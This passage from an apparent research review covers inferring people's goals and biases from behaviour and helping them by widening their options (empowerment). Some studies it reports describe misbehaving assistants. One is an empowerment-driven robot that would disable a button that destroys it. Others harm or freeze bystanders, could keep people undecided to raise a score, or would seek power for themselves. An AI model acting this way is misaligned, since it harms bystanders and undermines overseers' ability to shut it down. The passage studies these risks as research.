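Asking people what they want does not remove the ambiguity, because an answer is also behaviour that a planner has to explain. Someone who says "I wanted the glass" might want the glass, or might have a planner that produces this sentence regardless of what they want. Christiano's table of behaviour already includes the person's answer to every possible question.

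To treat speech as evidence, the assistant has to assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. This assumption is very safe when someone asks for a glass of water, but less safe for larger matters, since even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values.

Looking inside the brain would add information that behaviour lacks, because exactly opposite rewards can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. She might call because she wants money and expects to win, judging by the cards, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and expects to lose, judging by how confident he seems.

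If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation of her behaviour is correct. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half. But this only works if a variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Neurons have no labels, so a scientist would first have to work out what each pattern of activity means, which also takes assumptions. Brain scans still seem a promising source of evidence, since they could rule out many planners that behaviour alone can't.

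Evolution might also make some planners more likely than others, because some biases may be efficient shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this constraint to be extremely difficult to use in practice. They also reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly what evolution optimises for. Christiano similarly argues that the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which an assistant should not pursue.

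### Testing the person instead of watching

An assistant can also change the situation and see how the person responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when this helps in a simple model. In the model, a person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail and learns from the results, which they may misperceive. The observer sees only the choices.

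If an option succeeds with probability $\mu$, and the person perceives a success with probability $s$ after a real success and $v$ after a failure, the option seems to them to succeed with probability

$$\nu = s\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose two ways of gripping a cup work 80% and 50% of the time, and a person mistakes half of the successes for failures but recognises every failure. A second person sees every outcome correctly, but their grips work only 40% and 25% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that the two people's choices have the same probabilities, however long an observer watches. In simulations, standard classifiers told them apart no better than chance.

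An observer who also saw the results could tell them apart, so this ambiguity is easier to resolve than Armstrong and Mindermann's. But the formula also allows a sign reversal. Someone who perceives every success as a failure and every failure as a success ($s = 0$, $v = 1$) will come to prefer the worse grip, just as someone who perceives results accurately would in a world where that grip is better.

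An observer can detect one kind of confirmation bias by intervening. People with this bias tend to perceive an option's failures as successes when they are confident in that option. The observer makes the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types almost completely if the observer could force the choices, and 27 if it could not. The test does not detect a person who only overlooks successes, because that person perceives failures correctly.

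Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. No real people took part in the test, and it works only because the observer assumes in advance what the bias would look like. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers interventions, because their observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

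### What an added assumption can settle

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn about a person who is still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the observer makes only the fairly weak assumption that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can find the best option by copying the person's latest choice. But it cannot find out how much better that option is, because someone who settles on thrillers might like them slightly more than comedies or vastly more.

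If the person instead gradually becomes noisily rational, their remaining mistakes reveal the size of the difference, but only to an observer who knows $\beta$, which is a fact about the planner. Someone who ends up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% values thrillers about 1 unit more if $\beta = 1$, but only half a unit more if $\beta = 2$.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead assume a limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. Suppose the rewards for a cup and a bowl are not negative and add up to 1. If one person takes the bowl, and their choice is at most 0.2 worse than the best, the cup's reward can be at most 0.6. If another person with the same reward function takes the cup, with a limit of 0.1, the cup's reward must be at least 0.45. If both limits were 1, the same choices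 would allow the cup's reward to be anything from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues prove that enough imperfect people can reveal which rewards make the truly best behaviour optimal, if their behaviour is varied enough and the limits are tight enough.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action whose largest possible loss is smallest across the reward functions that remain. In the example, fetching the cup loses at most 0.1 and fetching the bowl at most 0.2, so the robot should fetch the cup. This caution is useful once assumptions have narrowed the set of reward functions. If every reward function is still possible, the half-maximal regret bound applies again.

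An observer can also assume the reward and learn about the planner. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win, and could therefore infer what the servers believed about their serves.

### Whether there is a reward to find

All of these methods assume that the person has a reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that behaviour is easier to explain without one. In its account, people construct their preferences in the moment from memories, social context and their sense of who they are, and maximising a reward is just one script they can learn. The paper appeals to Occam's razor, since its theory needs neither a built-in maximiser nor a separate utility function for every context.

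Christiano had also suspected that progress in cognitive science might show the question to be badly posed. That would explain why the right pair is so hard to find. But if a person's preferences depend on how someone asks about them, the assistant still has to choose which ones to serve, and it can't make that choice from behaviour alone either.

### Narrow goals

Many useful systems do not have to solve the general problem. Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is one such domain, but designing a city or running a company probably is not. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that ambiguity and wrong models of behaviour will never fully disappear "except possibly in very narrow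 domains".

The largest real application that Rawat and Rust know of supports this. A system for Google Maps learned what travellers care about from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Its designers could reasonably assume that drivers mostly want to arrive quickly and safely.

A similar problem arises when a robot arm has five objects in front of it. Its designer has excluded the degenerate pairs by listing five goals and assuming that people mostly steer towards the one they want. But a wrong assumption about errors can still do harm, as it did when the camera misplaced the food in Javdani and colleagues' feeding study. If the designer had assumed that a steady push in one direction is usually deliberate, the same joystick data could have shown that the camera was wrong.

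## Modelling the ways people err

A system cannot separate what a person wants from the person's errors by observing behaviour alone, so it needs an assumption about the errors. The noisily rational model treats errors as random, but many are not. For example, a pilot who misjudges how far a drone coasts will overshoot every time. Researchers have tried to model errors more realistically, either by specifying one kind of error in advance or by learning the errors from data.

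### False beliefs about the controls

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people steer sensibly given what they believe about the machine, but that those beliefs are wrong. Suppose a drone is drifting right at 3 metres per second and the pilot wants it to move left at 1 metre per second. The pilot thinks the stick sets the speed, so they push it left with a strength of 1. In fact the stick changes the speed, and the drone keeps moving right at 2 metres per second. The push was far too weak, but it would have been exactly right if the stick worked as the pilot believed.

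The method first learns these beliefs from tasks whose goals the researchers know. Let $\hat T$ be the person's internal dynamics model, meaning the transition rule they believe in, and let $R_i$ be the reward in task $i$. The person chooses inputs in the noisily rational way, but expects the results that $\hat T$ predicts:

$$\pi_i(u \mid x) \propto \exp Q_i(x,u), \qquad Q_i(x,u) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \hat T}\Big[R_i(x,u,x') + \gamma \log \sum_{u'} \exp Q_i(x',u')\Big]$$

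The software looks for the $\hat T$ that makes the recorded inputs most probable. It adjusts $\hat T$ and every $Q_i$ together, with a penalty for violating the second equation.

Identifying $\hat T$ requires recordings of several tasks. If every recording shows someone flying to the same pad, a $\hat T$ in which every input leads straight to that pad can explain them. Using several tasks rules this out, because the same $\hat T$ has to explain the recordings from every task.

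Once it has learned $\hat T$, the system can help with a new task without knowing the goal. It works out which next state the person expected, and executes the action that comes closest to producing it:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat T(x' \mid x,u)\,\|\,T(x' \mid x,a)\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the drone pilot, the answer is a push of 4 metres per second to the left, which turns 3 to the right into 1 to the left.

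Twelve people played Lunar Lander, 45 games alone and 45 with this help. The physics that best explained their play was slower than the game's real physics, and they flew as if they underestimated gravity. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often ($p < 0.0001$ for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and they took 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

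Some participants played with help first, so the system used a model fitted to earlier players. A model fitted afterwards to each person's own games matched it, which suggests that the players made the same mistake. But that mistake may not have been a false belief. Someone who understands the game but reacts slowly might also play as if it ran slower, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version.

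The same correction can improve reward inference. In a simulated grid where a person had the direction buttons mixed up, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards, but inferred accurate ones when it used the learned beliefs. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked much worse, as expected from the impossibility result.

The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, although new users presumably learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied people who gradually improve. An observer who knows $\beta$ can work from simple counts of these people's past choices, because the early mistakes average out over time.

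### Impatience and short planning

People also err when they understand the world correctly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models impatience with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, a person prefers 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow, because the 110 dollars is discounted to 55. But the same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, because the discounted values are 3.44 and 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the 100 dollars.

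In the paper's main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. A person who foresees the temptation takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The software models many possible people, with different tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness, and uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of these traits best explain the observed walks.

In one test, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The software put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 0.59. A model that did not account for impatience inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is not clearly a majority, but it is well above the one-third of walks that ended at the café. Because the walker was imaginary,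 the experiment can test whether the software's inferences match people's, but not whether either are correct.

Planning only a few steps ahead can look like giving in to temptation, because the person settles for a small reward nearby without considering a larger one farther away. Each bias added to the model also makes more explanations possible. When the walker might also not have known whether a shop was open, both the software and human judges rated false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation as explanations.

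### Learning the biases from data

A list of named biases will always leave some out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* describes an attempt to learn a model of how a person plans. A neural network receives a map and a reward function and predicts how the person would act. The software can then work backwards through the network to find the reward function that best explains new behaviour.

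The impossibility result applies if the planner can be anything, so the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that they knew the rewards in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal. When some rewards are known, the network learns the planner from those tasks and then infers the rewards in the other tasks. When the person is assumed to be close to optimal, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and the software then adjusts the planner and rewards together.

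They tested this on twelve simulated demonstrators moving through grids. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half acted noisily. The score is the share of the possible reward that an optimal planner collects when it follows the inferred reward function:

| Model of the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
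| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither | 2.6% |

Learning therefore scored 7 to 10 points higher than assuming noisy rationality, but only with the extra assumptions. It also lost some performance because a neural network plans only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%.

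The researchers concluded that this loss far exceeds the benefit of learning. That seems too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators, since the exact planner scored 8.7% with two of them and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve. Better networks might also reduce the loss. But no real people took part, and people may well plan differently in different tasks.

### A habit that looks like a preference

Any of these methods can end up with a wrong model of the person, and more data may then only make the system more confident in its mistake. Suppose someone wants a cup on the right, and the only other object is a bowl on the left. Their thumb habitually slips left, so they push left 60% of the time when they want the cup and 90% of the time when they want the bowl. A noisily rational model leaves out the habit and assumes that 80% of pushes go towards the goal. Starting from even odds, the system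 observes six pushes to the left and four to the right:

| Model | Left pushes if the goal is the cup | Left pushes if the goal is the bowl | Probability of the bowl |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Noisily rational | 20% | 80% | 0.94 |
| Includes the habit | 60% | 90% | 0.04 |

In the noisily rational model, each left push multiplies the odds of the bowl by 4 and each right push divides them by 4, so the odds end up at 16 to 1. In the model with the habit, a right push still divides the odds by 4, but a left push multiplies them by only 1.5, because this person often pushes left anyway.

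After 100 pushes in the same proportions, the noisily rational model would put the odds at about a trillion to one in favour of the bowl. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't fix this, because the system would still become certain, only more slowly. If the model assumed that only 60% of pushes go towards the goal, ten pushes would still give the bowl a probability of 0.69.

### How much a small error matters

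The model without the habit is badly wrong, but even a slightly wrong model can lead to very wrong rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose reward function is very far from the inferred one. This person differs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording, which is unlikely to be true of a real person.

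They also proved a more hopeful result. Let $\theta$ be the true reward parameters, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi$ the person's real policy and $\hat\pi$ the assumed one. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, with constant $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big]$$

so halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the rewards. Roughly, the condition means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. It sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

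In simulations of false beliefs and short-sightedness, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred rewards. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. As they gradually changed the assumed model from near-optimal play to this network, the inferred landing site became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but each step mixed in more of the correct model, and real improvements may not be so direct.

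Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring the distance between reward parameters, because a tiny reward and its opposite are close by that measure but rank all policies in opposite order. Their own measure compares how reward functions rank policies.

By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the noisily rational one, is safe against even tiny errors in the observed policy. Suppose one person values the cup 0.01 more than the bowl and another values it 0.01 less. With $\beta = 1$, the first chooses the cup 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. That mistake would do little harm, because neither person has a strong preference, but the measure doesn't account for the size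 of the rewards.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate $\gamma$ can lead to a very different reward function. This happens because the bonus $\gamma h(x') - h(x)$ from the previous section cancels out only if $\gamma$ is exactly right. If the model uses 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, a bonus of $h = 1{,}000$ leaves 10 units of spurious reward. The same problem arises if the model is slightly wrong about how the world responds. A wrong $\beta$ does not change which policies the inferred reward function ranks highest, but it still makes a system too confident or too cautious after a few pushes.

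The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on a very wide range of possible reward functions, including some with huge bonuses that cancel, and they acknowledge that a narrower range might avoid some of these failures. Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of a landing pad. A robot arm with five listed objects is closer to Hong and colleagues' experiments, as long as the person's goal is on the list.

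### When mistakes are informative

A known bias can make a person's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational planner, including ones that were short-sighted, overoptimistic or too confident that they could control random events. When the observer knew the bias, seven of the eight revealed more about their rewards than a perfectly rational planner did, at least at some strengths of the bias. The exception was a planner that perceived gains and losses in a distorted way.

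A rational person may act the same way whatever they want. For example, someone who always chooses thrillers does not show how much they prefer them. Occasional mistakes would reveal the strength of that preference.

In a driving simulation with four possible preferences, a driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged similarly under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing about which preference the driver had. A driver who planned only 3 steps ahead gave the observer about as much information as ruling out two of the four. The revealing behaviour was overtaking by going off the road, which nobody would want to encourage in real traffic.

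The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the observer treated a biased planner as noisily rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. But a rough model was often good enough. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually beat assuming noisy rationality, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. All of these people were simulated, because researchers cannot assign biases to real people or check what they truly want.

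### Language models as models of human error

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people's mistakes, so they might supply the missing model of human error. However, *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that these models show human-like biases partly because they misinterpret people's behaviour as evidence of what people prefer, much as the noisily rational system did with the slipping thumb. Even scientific studies that clearly describe a behaviour as biased might strengthen that bias in a model trained on them.

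*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) concerns the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. If this training makes a model less like a person, the assistants people use may be poor stand-ins for the people they help.

A more modest approach keeps the noisily rational model but changes $\beta$ from one rating to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this to people's ratings of AI answers. Suppose one answer is worth 1 unit more than another. A rater should prefer it 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but only 52.5% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, so a rating with a low $\beta$ has little influence on the learned reward. The method sets $\beta$ for each rating because lowering it for every rating on a misleading question would also discount the raters who were not misled. It can reduce the weight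 of a biased rating, but it cannot infer what the rater would have preferred without the bias.

### When no listed goal fits

A system can also allow for the possibility that its model is wrong. As described earlier, Zurek and colleagues estimate a separate $\hat\beta_g$ for each goal, which is low when the goal explains the person's movement badly. They call this estimate situational confidence, and use it to set the system's share of control:

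$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1}{\hat\beta_{g^*}}\right)$$

where $g^*$ is the likeliest goal. Suppose a person has made a three-dimensional movement lasting 20 time steps, and the constant $\lambda$ is 5. If the movement cost 10 more than the best one for that goal, $\hat\beta$ is 2 and the system gets half the control. If it cost 55 more, $\hat\beta$ is 0.5 and the person keeps all of it.

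Other measures of uncertainty can miss a goal that is not on the list. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* describes a system that infers goals from the operator's gaze and the arm's motion, and sets the level of autonomy by the entropy of its belief. The system cut retrieval times by at least 61% compared with two similar methods. But in the earlier example of the unlisted jar, the belief settled at 0.91 for the cup, which gives an entropy of only 0.44 bits out of a possible 1, so the belief would also seem fairly certain by this measure.

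A method can also score well on a performance measure while keeping people from their goal. In one of Zurek and colleagues' tasks, people had to pour from a cup at a place the system did not know about. Ordinary blending scored best on smoothness of movement, apparently because it forced people smoothly towards the wrong goal and kept them from pouring.

Situational confidence can also fail, because a habit can produce a movement that fits the wrong goal well. If the slipping thumb happens to send the arm along an efficient path to the bowl, and the bowl is the wrong goal, $\hat\beta$ for the bowl is high and the system helps the person reach it.

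## Helping by widening a person's options

Some researchers have left out the step of inferring a person's goal, so a slip of the thumb can't mislead the system about what that goal is. Instead, an assistant could try to increase the person's ability to bring about different outcomes, and leave the choice among them to the person. For example, a robot that clears a blocked hallway helps a person reach any room at the end of it, so it doesn't need to infer which room they want.

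### Measuring options in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this ability called empowerment. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \max_{p(u)} I(u; x'), \qquad I(u;x') = H(x') - H(x' \mid u)$$

Here $u$ is an action or a sequence of actions, $x'$ is the state a fixed number of steps later, and $H$ is entropy in bits. The term $H(x')$ is large when many outcomes are possible, and $H(x' \mid u)$ is large when the outcome is uncertain even if we know the person's actions. The maximum covers every way of choosing actions, so empowerment describes what the person could do, regardless of what they actually do.

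Suppose a person is about to leave a room. If only one door is open, they end up in the same place whatever they do, and their empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If four open doors lead to different rooms, it is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Unreliable controls reduce empowerment. With two open doors and a wheelchair that goes to the wrong one 10% of the time, it is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

An extra option counts only if the person can use it to get somewhere new. *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors, one too small for the person and two leading to the same place. Opening the fourth door and one of the two that share a destination gives the person 1 bit of empowerment, and opening the remaining doors adds nothing.

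### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment $\mathcal{E}_H$, with a weight $c$, to the rest of the assistant's reward:

$$R = R_0 + c\,\mathcal{E}_H$$

$R_0$ covers general aims such as avoiding collisions. Computing empowerment takes too long for a machine that moves continuously, so the researchers also devised a faster proxy. The software simulates several random continuations from the current state and measures the variance of their final states.

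The variance of final states is a crude proxy for how many options a person has. Two doors ten metres apart give a variance of 25, while four doors in a row, a metre apart, give only 1.25, although they offer more choice. Using the proxy also requires random disturbances to be about equally strong everywhere, because a gust of wind spreads out the final states without giving the person any control.

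The first test used a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by blocks that were too heavy to move. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. These are the results over 100 goals when the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goal inference, two goals including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
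| Goal inference, two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was the better method when its list of possible goals was short and correct, and it needed about half as many steps. With a wrong or very long list, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed stuck. A real person would probably signal that the block was in the way. When the person started in a corner behind two blocks, goal inference with a wrong list still succeeded 92% of the time.

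The second test used the proxy as a bonus in training a copilot for Lunar Lander, similar to the one by Reddy and colleagues. Twenty people played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it ($p < 0.0001$). The copilot trained with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft, since a player can take a stable craft to more places. Players agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also felt more in control with it, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

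The copilot in this study still earned a reward for landing at the right site, so the result shows that empowerment is a useful addition to a goal-based reward, but not that it can replace one. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing.

### Learning the measure from experience

Random simulations become a poor guide when there are many objects to move. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced them with a learned estimate. They also changed the quantity to what they call effective empowerment, the information that the person's actions carry under their actual behaviour:

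$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(u_t; x^+ \mid x_t)\Big]$$

Here $x^+$ is a randomly drawn future state, with sooner states more likely. Because the objective sums over time, it rewards the assistant for leading the person to states where their choices will matter later.

The estimate comes from contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell real pairs from false ones. One network receives the present state and both players' actions, and has to pick out the future state that really followed from a batch of others. Another does the same without the person's action. The difference between their scores estimates the following ratio, apart from a constant, and the assistant receives it as its reward:

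$$\log \frac{P(x^+ \mid x, u)}{P(x^+ \mid x)}$$

In the unreliable wheelchair example, suppose the person steers for each of the two doors equally often. When the chair goes where they steered, the ratio is $0.9/0.5$, which gives a reward of 0.85 bits. When it goes to the wrong door, the ratio is $0.1/0.5$, which gives −2.32 bits. The average reward is 0.53 bits, as before. If someone closes one of the doors, steering no longer affects the outcome, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

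Myers and colleagues also proved what they believe is the first formal link between empowerment and reward. Let $J$ be the reward that a noisily rational person earns, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J, \quad\text{or}\quad J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

So more empowerment raises a lower bound on the average reward, though the reward itself may not rise. The proof assumes that what happens in the long run does not depend on the present state, so it does not cover irreversible accidents, such as breaking a cup.

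It also assumes that rewards are spread evenly, so no state is more likely to be valuable than any other. Suppose a robot can open either the kitchen door or the doors to three other rooms. Opening the three doors gives the person 1.58 bits, and opening only the kitchen door gives 0. If the person is equally likely to want each room, opening the three doors gives them access to the one they want 75% of the time. If they want the kitchen 90% of the time, it does so only 10% of the time. Myers and colleagues say that uneven rewards would need a correction favouring the states more likely to be valuable, but that correction requires an estimate of what people tend to want.

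They tested the method on the grid of blocks and on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together. On the grid, the variance proxy did about as well as the new method with two blocks, but with more blocks it did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In Overcooked, the partner was a simulated cook trained by imitation, and the scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Learned empowerment | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random |
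|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Reward inference was a weak baseline for comparison, because it barely beat random movement in one kitchen and did no better than random movement in the other two. The experiments also had no human participants.

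### People who have already chosen

Acting on a choice usually closes off other options. A landed spacecraft can go to fewer places than a hovering one, and Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that aimed only to widen people's options would therefore have a reason to discourage them from having children, which Myers and colleagues don't want.

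Another problem with effective empowerment is that it depends on how varied the person's behaviour is. With four open doors, someone who wanders at random has 2 bits. Someone who goes to the kitchen 97% of the time and to each other room 1% of the time has only 0.24 bits, although they may be getting what they want. An assistant could in principle raise its score by keeping people undecided. The original measure avoids this by covering every way of acting, but it then counts options that a real person might be unable to use.

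Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, answer part of this by counting goals that the person could actually attain. Let $C_g$ be the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they wanted it, reduced a little for delay. Their measure of the person's power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta > 1$ makes a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. They suggest $\zeta = 2$. Suppose a noisily rational person with $\beta = 2$ picks from a menu, and the option they want is worth 1 to them and the others nothing:

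| Options | Chance of picking the wanted one | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 | 0.65 |

Empowerment keeps growing as options are added, while $C_g$ peaks at about six options. $C_g$ can also justify asking a person to confirm an order. In one example, where the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, asking once raises $C_g$ from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it very slightly.

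The assistant no longer has to find out what the person wants, but it still needs a model of how the person would act, including the mistakes they would make, for every goal they might have. The analysis covers only small, simplified situations, and some of the predicted behaviour is worrying. The robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently remove its help.

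### Harm to bystanders

Widening one person's options may narrow someone else's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a second person, the bystander, to the grid. They tried four measures of the user's options, including empowerment, the variance proxy and the count of reachable states from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021). Under all four, the assistant freed its user by pushing a box into the bystander's corridor, although the two people were not competing for anything.

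In a revised version of the paper, Yang and colleagues generated 400 small layouts and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted randomly. They also tested an assistant that pursued the user's goal:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
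| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, but those in the last two are. The goal-pursuing assistant often froze the bystander when they moved near the user, presumably to keep them from getting in the way. The empowerment calculation treats the bystander as moving at random, which may explain why the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze them. On this evidence, neglect of bystanders is a problem for any assistant that serves one person, and widening that person's options makes it somewhat less severe. The grids were only five squares wide and the user started boxed in, so the rates are weak evidence about a real home.

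The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

A plain sum doesn't prevent a very unequal result. If the user and the bystander have 2 bits each, the sum is 4, and it is also 4 if the user has everything. Heitzig and Potham instead combine the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ as

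$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

With $\xi = 1$, the even split scores 1 and the uneven one −0.09. A larger $\xi$ protects the least powerful person more strongly. Someone still has to choose $\xi$, and the formula doesn't remove the conflict between the user's interests and the bystander's.

### Coding assistants that stop at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often begin a suggestion well but then commit the programmer to something they didn't intend. The method trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

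The method builds its training examples from existing programs, so nobody has to rate suggestions. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.32$, the limit is 0.80. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.40, their combined probability is 0.90 after three pieces and 0.36 after four, so the training example ends after the third.

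The link with empowerment is weaker than in the earlier work. An action that is easy to predict can't carry much information about the future, so the programmer loses little influence by leaving it to the assistant. But an unpredictable action isn't necessarily important. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

One assistant trained this way more than doubled the share of problems that a simulated programmer solved, compared with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people work on a coding problem with the trained assistant and with an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (word fragments). 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more ($p = 0.015$). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had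 accepted from it.

The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may just have liked being interrupted less. The study used $\eta = 4$, which lets a continuation run until its probability falls to about 6%, so the assistant completed a lot of code that was far from obvious. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, where the aim is clear from the start.

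A person can also like an assistant without being empowered by it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found severe disempowerment in only a small percentage of conversations, but thousands of potentially disempowering conversations happen every day. It warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's longer-term control.

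It also matters whose empowerment the software maximises. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the agents' own empowerment as an indicator of how capable they are. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power in general.

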